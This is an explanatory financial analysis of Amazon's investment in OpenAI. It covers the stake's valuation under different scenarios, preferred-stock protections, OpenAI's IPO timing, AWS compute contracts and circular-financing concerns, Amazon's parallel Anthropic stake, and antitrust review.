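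The other $4.5 billion came from Anthropic's convertible notes. Amazon revalues these notes regularly but doesn't include the gains in its profit until the notes convert into shares. At the end of March, it still had $36.3 billion of such gains that it had not yet included in profit.

Amazon (2026) reported other income of $53.4 billion in the second quarter, "primarily from our investments in Anthropic". Higher prices in Anthropic's funding rounds probably explain much of it, and further conversions of notes may explain some of the rest. Amazon's summary of the quarter does not divide the total between them.

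The $53.4 billion is a paper gain, not money Amazon received. When an investor buys new Anthropic shares at a higher price, the money goes to Anthropic, but the price is evidence that Amazon's own shares are worth more. Amazon's cash flow statement therefore subtracts the $53.4 billion from net income of $62.6 billion. After other adjustments, such as adding back $20.0 billion of depreciation, Amazon's operations brought in $45.4 billion of cash. Most of the tax on the gain was not due yet. Amazon paid $2.7 billion of income tax in cash that quarter and postponed $17.7 billion.

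The gain also distorted Amazon's earnings per share, which rose from $1.68 to $5.75 in a year. Sapariya and colleagues rightly warned that the increase "should be viewed in context".

### What buyers have paid since March

Amazon's purchases between April and July are poor evidence of what OpenAI was worth at the time, because the two companies had fixed the price in February. The employee share sale in August is somewhat better evidence. Employees sold about $7 billion of stock at an unchanged valuation of $852 billion, which comes to roughly 10 million shares at the price Amazon paid. But the company usually sets the price in such a sale, and employees can only accept or refuse it. The sale therefore shows the price OpenAI was willing to arrange, and outside investors might have paid more.

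By September, investors were proposing a higher valuation of $1.2 trillion, and OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion, according to a report at the end of the month (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*).

OpenAI raised less money than it wanted, and at a lower valuation. On 6 November investors including SoftBank and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, wired $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Six days later 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC figure of $15 billion, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) still gave about $11 billion on 2 December. The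 higher figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. OpenAI has cut its target to $20 billion at most, and the round remains open, according to EconoTimes.

The November price is the best evidence of the stake's value, but it comes from an $11 billion sale of less than 1% of the company. OpenAI could not find buyers for $30 billion of shares even after it lowered the price, so Amazon could hardly have sold its $73 billion stake on the same terms. SoftBank also had less reason to bargain than a new investor, because a higher valuation raises the value of the many OpenAI shares it already owned.

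Investors were also paying for a lot of expected growth. OpenAI's net revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of September, up 77% from a year earlier, according to a Financial Times figure cited by Deutscher. The valuation was 25 times that annual revenue. Reuters reported that enthusiasm for AI companies had cooled over the previous month.

### The stake at different valuations

Multiplying Amazon's 5.87% by any valuation of OpenAI gives an estimate of the stake's value, as long as OpenAI issues no more shares. The last row of the table shows the case where OpenAI does issue more and the new investors end up with 10% of the company.

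| Value of OpenAI | Amazon's percentage | Price per share | Value of the stake | Gain or loss on $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 5.87% | $404 | $29 billion | Loss of $21 billion |
| $852 billion | 5.87% | $688 | $50 billion | None |
| $1 trillion | 5.87% | $807 | $59 billion | Gain of $9 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 5.87% | $1,211 | $88 billion | Gain of $38 billion |
| $1 trillion, with 10% dilution | 5.28% | $726 | $53 billion | Gain of $3 billion |

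At a $1 trillion valuation, 10% dilution removes two-thirds of Amazon's gain, because $100 billion of that valuation is money the new investors have just put in. With that dilution, Amazon would break even at an OpenAI valuation of about $947 billion. OpenAI expects to burn tens of billions of dollars a year, so it will probably sell more shares, and the rows without dilution probably overstate the stake's value for dates well into the future.

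Valuing the stake at the 5% given in most press reports would make it worth $62.5 billion in November. That figure is more than $10 billion too low if the share numbers in Amazon's filing are more accurate.

### What preferred stock would protect

Series C stock would protect Amazon best if OpenAI were sold at a low price or closed down. The exact terms are unpublished, but suppose Amazon has the usual right to be repaid first. If a buyer paid $500 billion for OpenAI, Amazon could take back its $50 billion instead of receiving $29 billion for its percentage stake. If the buyer paid $1 trillion, Amazon would do better to convert its shares and take $59 billion.

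The protection is weaker if OpenAI has too little money to repay every investor with a preferred claim. For example, suppose OpenAI failed and had $61 billion left after paying its debts, which come first. If only the investors in the $122 billion round had preferred claims, and all ranked equally, each would get half of its money back, so Amazon would receive $25 billion. It could receive less, because investors from earlier rounds might rank beside it or ahead of it.

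A fall in the share price alone would not entitle Amazon to a refund. If OpenAI sold new shares below $687.69, the adjustable conversion price would give Amazon some extra common shares, but how many depends on a formula the companies have not published. Most private companies use a weighted average, which takes account of how many cheap shares the company sells:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) / (A + C)

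Here A is the number of shares before the sale, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number it actually buys. Suppose OpenAI raised $50 billion at $400 a share. A is 1,239 million, B is 73 million and C is 125 million, so the conversion price would fall from $687.69 to about $661. Amazon's 72.7 million preferred shares would then convert into 75.6 million common shares. At $400 each, these would be worth $30.2 billion instead of $29.1 billion. The adjustment would offset about $1 billion of Amazon's $21 billion loss.

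A "full ratchet", which is much rarer, would cut the conversion price to $400. Amazon would then get 125 million common shares, worth its original $50 billion at that price, and the other shareholders would bear the cost.

Amazon could have even less protection if OpenAI went public at a low valuation, because its preferred stock becomes common stock when OpenAI lists. At a $500 billion listing, Amazon would own about $29 billion of common stock and would have lost any right to get its money back first. Some companies' preferred stock converts automatically only if the listing price is above a minimum, but Amazon and OpenAI have not disclosed whether Series C has such a minimum.

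### OpenAI's plans to list

OpenAI filed a confidential draft for its IPO on 8 June 2026 and began to reconsider the timing within weeks. It could list in 2026, probably at a valuation below $1 trillion, or wait until 2027. Sam Altman was holding out for $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). A listing at $900 billion would have valued Amazon's stake at about $53 billion, so selling early would have brought little profit.

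On 19 August, chief financial officer Sarah Friar told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). Going public earlier depended on continued growth (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). The following month, Altman ruled out going public in 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI’s Next Round*).

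In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes.

That is the best current estimate, but OpenAI has already missed one target, and it could be ready to list and still choose not to. Its need for money makes another long delay less likely. Even the full $20 billion raise would cover only about six months of the $40 billion it expects to burn in 2027. But weak demand for the private round may mean that public investors would not pay $1.25 trillion either, which would give OpenAI a reason to wait.

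### How Amazon could sell

Amazon could try to sell privately before the listing, but private companies usually restrict such sales, often by requiring company approval or reserving the right to buy the shares themselves. Few investors could afford a large part of the stake, and a public market would give Amazon many more buyers.

After a listing, a lock-up would probably stop Amazon from selling at first. In a lock-up, existing shareholders agree not to sell for a set period, usually about 180 days, so that heavy selling does not push down the price. Amazon expects limits of this kind, according to 金融界's summary of Amazon's July report. If OpenAI listed on 15 June 2027 with a 180-day lock-up, Amazon could first sell on Monday 13 December. With the same lock-up, a listing in the first half of 2027 would put that date between July and the end of December.

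The real terms may differ. Some companies release locked-up shares in stages, and the banks that run a listing can usually end a lock-up early. OpenAI could also include some of Amazon's shares in the offering, which would let Amazon sell them on the first day.

US securities law also restricts resale, because Amazon bought the shares directly from OpenAI in a private sale. SEC Rule 144 generally lets investors resell such shares to the public after six months, once the company has been publishing regular reports for at least 90 days. The time Amazon has held the preferred stock normally counts toward the six months, even after it becomes common stock. Amazon finished buying in July 2026, so it should meet both requirements by the end of a 180-day lock-up.

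The rule would be stricter if Amazon counted as an "affiliate", meaning a shareholder with control over OpenAI. In any three months, an affiliate may sell no more than 1% of the company's shares or their average weekly trading volume, whichever is larger. At the 1% limit, Amazon could sell about 12.4 million shares every three months and would need six such periods to sell its whole stake. Amazon is probably not an affiliate, since it owns less than 6% and has no known board seat. But insider-trading law could still stop it from selling at certain times, because AWS supplies OpenAI's computing and may learn of a delayed model or a cancelled order before the public does.

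After a listing, Amazon would also have to value its stake at the market price at the end of every quarter. This would apply even during the lock-up, because US accounting rules require companies to ignore contractual limits on selling when they value shares. A $100 change in OpenAI's share price would then raise or lower Amazon's pre-tax profit by about $7.3 billion. Amazon's stake in Rivian, an electric vehicle maker, had a similar effect in 2022, when a fall in Rivian's share price contributed to a net loss for Amazon even though its own operations made a profit.

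## How much of the money returns to Amazon

OpenAI has agreed to spend $138 billion on AWS, nearly three times the $50 billion Amazon invested. Most of that revenue is years away and depends on OpenAI keeping to the contracts. AWS also has to spend heavily on chips, buildings and electricity to earn it.

### What OpenAI agreed to buy

The November 2025 contract was for $38 billion over several years. The February 2026 expansion added $100 billion over eight years and included about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. OpenAI's use of that capacity begins to build up in 2027, according to Amazon's first-quarter results (Amazon, 2026).

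If OpenAI spread the expansion's $100 billion evenly over eight years, it would spend $12.5 billion a year. That would add about 7% to AWS's sales, which were running at $184 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Actual payments will probably start lower and end higher. If OpenAI spent $4 billion in the first year and $8 billion in the second, it would have to spend an average of almost $15 billion a year over the remaining six.

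The 7% will also shrink if AWS grows as fast as Amazon expects. Andy Jassy forecast growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take AWS's annual sales to about $360 billion. OpenAI's average annual spending under the expansion would then be about 3.5% of those sales.

The eight-year term applies only to the $100 billion. The Chinese news report *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*, by 鲍 and 张, describes the whole $138 billion as an eight-year agreement, which would average $17.3 billion a year. But Amazon's filing describes the earlier contract only as "multi-year".

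The new AWS agreement with OpenAI that Amazon announced in October could be a large order for computing or something quite small. It has not changed the public totals. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), published two weeks after the announcement, put Amazon's contracts with the two AI developers at $248 billion, the sum of OpenAI's $138 billion and the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised.

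### Two gigawatts of Trainium

A gigawatt is a billion watts of electrical power. AI companies measure data centres this way because the electricity supply often limits how many chips a site can run. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, drew one kilowatt, 2 gigawatts would run two million chips. At two kilowatts each, it would run one million. (Neither is a published figure for Trainium.)

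At full power, OpenAI's 2 gigawatts of capacity would use about 17.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 1.6 million American homes. AWS added more than 3.8 gigawatts in the year to autumn 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*. At that pace, it could add OpenAI's share in about six months.

The amount of work a data centre can do with a given power supply can vary widely depending on its chips. OpenAI's commitment covers both Trainium3, which is already in use, and Trainium4, which Amazon expects to start delivering in 2027. Trainium4 should have six times the computing performance in FP4, a low-precision number format that makes AI models cheaper to run. If it drew twice the power, a gigawatt of Trainium4 would do three times as much of this work as a gigawatt of Trainium3. The companies have not disclosed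 how much of each chip OpenAI will get.

In its first-quarter report, Amazon added that the expansion "includes contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips", but did not explain them. AWS has probably promised OpenAI a certain level of performance, which would make sense because OpenAI was ordering a chip that did not yet exist in volume. If the chips delivered only 80% of the promised speed, for example, AWS might have to supply 25% more of them for the same total price. A worse failure might let OpenAI buy less. The $100 billion therefore probably depends partly on how well the chips perform.

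### Why $88 billion is not Amazon's gain

The $88 billion difference between the $138 billion that OpenAI will spend and the $50 billion that Amazon invested is not Amazon's gain, although people often mistake it for that.

One problem is that Amazon had paid everything by July 2026, while OpenAI's payments stretch into the 2030s. If Amazon could earn 8% a year elsewhere, eight yearly payments of $12.5 billion, or $100 billion in total, would be worth about $72 billion today.

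The $138 billion is sales, and AWS has to pay the cost of providing the service. At AWS's third-quarter operating margin of about 39%, those sales would produce about $53 billion of operating income. The margin on a contract this large is probably lower. At 20%, the operating income would be about $28 billion.

Amazon still owns the shares it received for the $50 billion, and they may be worth more or less than it paid. The subtraction also leaves out their value by counting the full $50 billion as a loss. The table combines the two results in four invented cases, before tax and without adjusting for timing.

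| Case | AWS operating income | Gain or loss on the shares | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spends $138 billion at a 39% margin; the shares are worth $73 billion, as in November 2026 | $53 billion | Gain of $23 billion | Gain of $76 billion |
| OpenAI spends $138 billion at a 20% margin; the shares are worth what Amazon paid | $28 billion | None | Gain of $28 billion |
| OpenAI spends $138 billion at a 20% margin; the shares become worthless | $28 billion | Loss of $50 billion | Loss of $22 billion |
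| OpenAI spends half as much at a 20% margin; the shares become worthless | $14 billion | Loss of $50 billion | Loss of $36 billion |

The last case would be worse in practice, because AWS would also own equipment it had bought for OpenAI and might struggle to rent to anyone else.

Even if OpenAI used all of Amazon's investment to pay AWS, that would cover at most 36% of the bill, and OpenAI would still have to find at least $88 billion from its customers, lenders or other investors.

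The amount of Amazon's money that returns depends on how it is counted, because OpenAI pools its cash and the published agreements don't reserve Amazon's investment for AWS. If the first $50 billion that OpenAI pays AWS counts as Amazon's, all of it returns in about four years, at $12.5 billion a year. If OpenAI instead spent the $50 billion on computing in proportion to its contracts, about $9 billion would reach AWS, which has about 19% of the $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts that AIStockWire counted. The rest would go to suppliers such as Oracle and Microsoft.

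### The backlog

When a customer signs a long contract, AWS adds the full amount to its backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted to buy but AWS has not yet provided. It counts the money as revenue as it provides the services. If a customer agreed to spend $10 billion over five years and used $1 billion of services in the first year, AWS would report $1 billion of revenue and $9 billion of backlog. Amazon's backlog figure covers contracts that originally ran for more than a year. In March 2026, those contracts had an average of 5.5 years left.

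AWS's backlog has nearly tripled in a year. *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (Chen, 2026) gives the June figure, and *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's October earnings call, gives the latest.

| End of | Backlog | Increase since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $200 billion | | Constellation Research |
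| March 2026 | $364 billion | $164 billion in six months | Amazon |
| June 2026 | $496 billion | $132 billion in three months | Chen |
| September 2026 | $578 billion | $82 billion in three months | 鲍 |

Amazon does not divide the backlog by customer, but the contract dates help to estimate how much comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI signed both of its contracts between September 2025 and March 2026, when the backlog rose by $164 billion. Anthropic amended its contract in the following quarter and must now spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The backlog rose by $132 billion that quarter.

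OpenAI's $138 billion is about 24% of the September backlog, and the two developers' $248 billion is about 43%. The true shares could be a little lower, because both companies have already used some of the services, or higher if OpenAI's unpriced new agreement is large.

These two commitments may not be equally firm. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explained that Anthropic owes its minimum whether or not it uses the computing. OpenAI has no public filing of this kind, and AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for $688 billion of its contracts, including the one with AWS. OpenAI may be just as tightly bound, but outsiders cannot check. Even under a binding contract, Amazon gets the money only if the customer can pay.

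### The charge of circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that has agreed to buy from it. The worry is that the supplier is paying for its own sales.

Suppose Amazon invests $1 billion in OpenAI, which spends it all on AWS, and the service costs AWS $600 million to provide. Amazon now has $600 million less cash. But under normal accounting rules, it reports $1 billion of sales and $400 million of operating income, and it has $1 billion of OpenAI shares on its balance sheet. If the shares become worthless, Amazon records a loss of $1 billion and is $600 million worse off overall. An ordinary customer spending its own $1 billion would have left Amazon $400 million better off.

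Amazon therefore gains from these sales only if its OpenAI shares are worth having, which investors who look only at AWS's growth may miss. The effect can also reinforce itself. Fast growth and a rising backlog encourage Amazon to build more data centres, while OpenAI's large supply of computing helps it raise more money from investors, and some of that money goes to AWS.

The arrangement also concentrates Amazon's risk, because a failure at OpenAI would reduce the value of Amazon's stake in the company, Amazon's sales and the return on its data centres at the same time. Amazon told shareholders that its maximum loss on such investments is generally limited to their book value and any further money it has promised. That is true of the stake itself, but the limit doesn't include lost sales or the cost of chips left unused.

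Around 2000, makers of telephone equipment similarly lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Lucent, one of the largest American makers, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telephone company. When Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, Lucent lost a customer and faced large losses on its loans. Many other young telephone companies failed in the same period, so equipment makers could not easily replace the lost orders.

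Amazon is better protected than Lucent was against missed payments, because AWS provides computing over time and can stop if OpenAI does not pay, whereas Lucent had already delivered its equipment. But Amazon would be more exposed in a bankruptcy, because it is a shareholder, and lenders such as Lucent normally have a claim ahead of shareholders. In return, Amazon gains if OpenAI's shares rise, which a lender would not.

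Money from Nvidia's $30 billion investment in the same funding round can also return to the investor, but less directly. OpenAI pays cloud companies for computing, and many of them buy Nvidia's chips to provide it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Nvidia "sits on both sides" of the AI developers' computing deals. Nvidia depends less than Amazon on any one of OpenAI's cloud contracts, since it can sell chips to several of the suppliers. However, OpenAI's commitment to use Amazon's Trainium chips reduces its need for Nvidia's.

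### How well the replies hold up

Amazon's best reply is that it has more demand than it can meet, so it has no need to buy customers. Jassy says customers have booked AWS's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*). On the October call, he said customers were taking capacity almost as soon as it was ready, and that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which works out to about 2.3 million a year.

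AWS's recent sales support this reply. They were about $13 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. OpenAI had not begun to use its 2 gigawatts of Trainium, so the $100 billion expansion explains little or none of the increase. Even if OpenAI spent the earlier $38 billion over just four years, that would be $2.4 billion a quarter, less than a fifth of the increase.

Other companies also want Trainium. Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all of its Trainium3 supply by mid-2026, and it lists Uber, Pinterest and some start-ups among them. It plans to start selling the chips outside AWS at the end of 2027. Without the $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic, the September backlog would still be about $330 billion, far more than the total backlog a year earlier.

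But of the other Trainium customers that Amazon names, only Anthropic is likely to need anything close to 2 gigawatts. Customers also have to adapt their software to the chip, so AWS could not quickly reassign OpenAI's capacity.

The shortage depends heavily on the same few buyers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed AI computing contracts that AIStockWire tracks. If OpenAI cut its orders, Oracle, Microsoft and others would have spare capacity at the same time as AWS, and prices would probably fall for all of them. Early signs suggest the shortage may be easing. By December, a headline in The Information mentioned unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

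Another reply is that the shares have value of their own, which the November funding supports. But Dina reported that two investors had told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public below its $1.25 trillion valuation unless the mood improved quickly.

These replies work well for the sales AWS has already made but are weaker for the backlog, much of which will become revenue only if OpenAI can pay its bills several years from now.

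### Whether OpenAI can pay

Unlike the weakest of the telephone start-ups, OpenAI has paying customers. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to more than $10.9 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The Financial Times's figure of $13.5 billion includes stock-based pay, which may explain the difference. On the $10.9 billion figure, OpenAI spent about $2 for every $1 it took in.

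At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was still running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Two months is too short to establish a trend. The measure is also informal, and OpenAI would not explain how it calculates it. In September it had given investors an annual figure of about $70 billion, then reported about $50 billion a month later.

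With revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI could afford AWS if AWS were its only large supplier, because an average year of the expansion would take a quarter of that revenue. But OpenAI has also made large commitments to other suppliers. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported that the company had raised its forecast for computing spending through 2030 to $750 billion. By December, press accounts, including Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), were describing the $750 billion as commitments. Spread over 2026 to 2030, it comes to $150 billion a year, three times OpenAI's current revenue.

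OpenAI expects growth to close the gap. It forecasts revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times what it expects for 2026, and its July presentation showed $350 billion in 2030. The 2027 target already looks hard to reach, because OpenAI would need to average more than twice its current revenue throughout the year, and its revenue has not risen since September. OpenAI is probably also in a similar position to Anthropic, which has to pay its cloud bills for years while its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

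OpenAI has time before its cash runs out. It held more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the Journal's report. If it burns about $11 billion in the last quarter of 2026, a quarter of its forecast for the year, and $40 billion in 2027, as it expects, it would have about $90 billion left at the end of 2027. That includes the $11 billion that investors paid in November. If revenue in 2027 were $70 billion instead of $105 billion and OpenAI cut no spending, it would have about $55 billion left.

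OpenAI can therefore very probably pay AWS for the first year or so of the Trainium capacity, even if its growth disappoints. The risk that it can't pay is greater in later years. In July it forecast that it would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, more than twice what it held in September, so it will need much more money from investors or lenders. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

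Even that forecast leaves some of the risk with suppliers. Stan explained that OpenAI's planned spending on computing could rise while its forecast cash burn fell because partners are financing much of the construction. A cloud company that builds a data centre for OpenAI pays for it first and recovers the cost from later payments by OpenAI, which still needs to raise money.

Investors already see trouble at OpenAI as bad for its suppliers. On 4 December, after the report of stalled revenue, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by 12%. Nvidia's fell by 8%, although a Senate hearing with its chief executive the day before had also unsettled investors.

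If OpenAI could not pay all its suppliers, an ordinary supplier would demand its money or give the capacity to another customer. Amazon could do the same, but a public dispute over unpaid bills could reduce the value of its own shares in OpenAI by billions of dollars. It might prefer to accept smaller or later payments, which would make AWS's backlog worth less than the contracted amount.

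## What it means that Amazon backs both OpenAI and Anthropic

By the time Amazon finished paying OpenAI, it had also invested $18 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and it may have to provide Anthropic with about $15 billion more. Each developer therefore buys computing from a company that owns part of its competitor, and sells its models through that same company.

### Amazon's investment in Anthropic

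Amazon bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, and some of them have converted to non-voting preferred stock, according to Amazon's first-quarter report. In April 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of non-voting preferred stock directly and agreed to make up to $20 billion more available later. It also received an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future funding rounds, which would reduce the $20 billion by the amount invested.

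Newsquawk reported that Amazon's purchases of Anthropic stock had reached $10 billion by the end of June. Zhang put the total commitment at up to $33 billion, of which Amazon had paid $18 billion. These figures are consistent if the second $5 billion of the quarter came from the option, which would have cut the later funding from $20 billion to $15 billion. The total could be less than $33 billion because Anthropic may never ask for the last part.

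At first Anthropic could draw nothing from this facility. More money becomes available each time AWS delivers an agreed amount of computing capacity, and Anthropic decides whether to take it. In return, Amazon receives new convertible notes, or common stock if Anthropic has gone public by then. The delivery milestones are unpublished, but if the $15 billion were spread evenly over 5 gigawatts, Anthropic could draw $3 billion for each gigawatt delivered. This arrangement is closer to circular financing than anything in the OpenAI deal, because Anthropic can draw the cash at about the time it has to start paying for the new capacity.

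The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic lists. If Anthropic listed at the end of March 2027, it could draw money until the end of September 2029.

Anthropic can use up to 5 gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips, according to Amazon's first-quarter results. It has also committed to run its models on Trainium for the next decade, according to Amazon's announcement of the April investment. Anthropic still buys computing from two other cloud companies.

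| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Convertible notes and preferred stock; notes or common stock for later draws | Series C preferred stock |
| Paid by August 2026 | $18 billion | $50 billion |
| Still to pay | Up to about $15 billion | Nothing |
| Voting rights | None on the preferred stock | Probably some, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors |
| Trigger for payment | AWS delivers capacity, then Anthropic asks for money | Amazon's own choice; milestones or a listing would have forced it |
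| Trainium capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts, from 2027 |
| Promised spending on AWS | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | $138 billion |
| Distribution | Models on Bedrock, not exclusive | Models on Bedrock, not exclusive; an exclusive right covers only Frontier |

Anthropic will probably draw the most money from the facility when other investors are offering less, so Amazon is more likely to have to pay in a bad market.

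### Why a cloud company would fund two rivals

According to 鲍's account of the October earnings call, Andy Jassy expects there to be six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years. He expects most companies to use several of them, sometimes in the same application. A company that cannot find the model it wants on AWS may move its data and the rest of its cloud spending elsewhere. In the third quarter, Amazon added models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai to Bedrock.

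But a cloud company does not need shares in a developer to sell its models. Amazon has reported that Bedrock carries models from Google, one of AWS's main rivals. Giving customers a wider choice is a better explanation for why Amazon wants commercial contracts with both developers than for why it would invest $68 billion.

Chips are a stronger reason. A new AI chip needs large customers who will adapt their software to it and report its faults. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, obtained internal documents about three earlier partnerships: Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and Microsoft's with OpenAI. The FTC's staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes at least one cloud company that saw its partnership as a way to stop a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. The FTC withheld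 the company's name, but the motive fits Amazon, because its own Trainium chips made up more than half of the 2.1 million AI chips that AWS received in the year to spring 2026.

Owning part of both developers also makes Amazon less dependent on either. If companies switched from Claude to OpenAI's models, Amazon could lose on one stake and gain on the other, and many of those customers could stay on Bedrock. This protects Amazon only if one developer succeeds at the other's expense, because a general fall in AI spending would hurt both developers and AWS's backlog with them.

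### What each side risks

Backing both developers gives Amazon information that each would want to keep from the other. The FTC staff found that cloud companies could see their partners' confidential finances, and that at least one saw weekly revenue figures. Another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, but redactions hide which company this was. Amazon could be tempted to do this because it develops its own Nova models.

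Even an order for computing capacity can reveal a company's plans. If OpenAI learned that Anthropic had asked AWS to double its capacity from March, it could guess that Anthropic was about to train a large model or expected a popular launch, and bring its own release forward. AWS's contracts almost certainly forbid such leaks, and a leak would badly damage Amazon's business with every other customer.

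Anthropic's work on chip design can help OpenAI even if no confidential information leaks. Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, on future generations of Trainium. If Anthropic's engineers find a way to make the chip faster, both companies will benefit from their work, because OpenAI rents the same chip.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also want the same chips at the same time. AWS has offered the two companies up to 7 gigawatts in total, nearly two years of new capacity at the pace it reached in 2025. Fortune reported in July that Amazon would be short of capacity even with this year's higher capital spending.

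If a fifth of the Trainium4 chips due in 2027 arrived late, AWS would have to decide who waited. Its financial interests would not give a clear answer:

- Amazon's Anthropic holdings are probably worth more than its OpenAI stake. In March they were already worth about as much as the OpenAI stake was in November, and Amazon has since bought more stock and recorded large further gains.
- Delivering capacity to Anthropic could require Amazon to provide more cash under the facility. It has already paid OpenAI in full.
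- Both cloud contracts contain obligations about the performance of AWS's chips, and the penalties may matter more than the value of either stake.

Smaller developers could lose more than OpenAI or Anthropic because they have no $100 billion contracts to help them secure chips. FTC staff found that one cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.

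Amazon's two stakes could in theory weaken competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, though this is the least convincing of the risks unless Amazon has more influence than the public documents suggest. If Amazon owned 15% of Anthropic (an invented figure) as well as its 5.9% of OpenAI, a price war that took $10 billion off the value of each company would cost Amazon about $2.1 billion, so it might prefer them to keep prices high. But Amazon has no known way to set either company's prices. Cheaper models would also attract more customers to AWS, which could easily be worth more to Amazon than the loss on its shares.

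### When a minority stake needs approval

In the United States, a buyer must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before it acquires voting shares above a set value, which was a little over $130 million in 2026. Stakes of up to 10% are exempt if the buyer holds them purely as an investment. Amazon might not qualify, because its Nova models compete with OpenAI's.

The definition of voting shares may matter more. For US merger filings, these are shares that let the holder vote for directors, and the Foundation appoints OpenAI's whole board, so Amazon's lawyers could have argued that no filing was required. But the commitment letter made certain regulatory approvals a condition of the $35 billion purchase, so the companies probably expected to file somewhere. US merger filings are confidential, and neither company has disclosed one for this deal.

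Amazon's Anthropic stock is easier to classify because it is non-voting. According to Newsquawk, using non-voting stock has historically kept such deals out of formal merger review, although they have still attracted antitrust attention. Neither route gives complete protection, because US law forbids any purchase of shares that may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer did not have to report it.

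The European Commission reviews mergers in which one company gains control of another, meaning decisive influence over its strategy. At least two of the companies must also normally each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). OpenAI is probably large enough, but Amazon's 5.9% stake, with no known veto over OpenAI's strategy, falls well short of control.

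### What counts as influence without control

British law covers more deals because it lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examine a deal that gives the buyer only "material influence", the ability to affect a company's strategy without controlling it. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, published in September 2024, is the closest precedent for the OpenAI deal.

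When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the partnership between Amazon and Anthropic, Amazon had invested $4 billion. It held no voting shares, but it had the right to advise Anthropic on important business questions and to receive early notice of a possible change of control so it could make a counteroffer. The CMA considered whether these rights and the commercial contracts together gave Amazon material influence, but did not decide the question. It found that the deal fell outside its powers because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies did not together supply 25% or more of any product or service in the UK. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) ended in November with the same result for Google's parent company.

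The CMA never reached the question of whether Amazon's investment in Anthropic harmed competition. The most common mistake about these cases is to treat them as findings that the partnerships were harmless. The headline of ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance* reflects that mistake, although the article correctly gives the reason for the CMA's decision.

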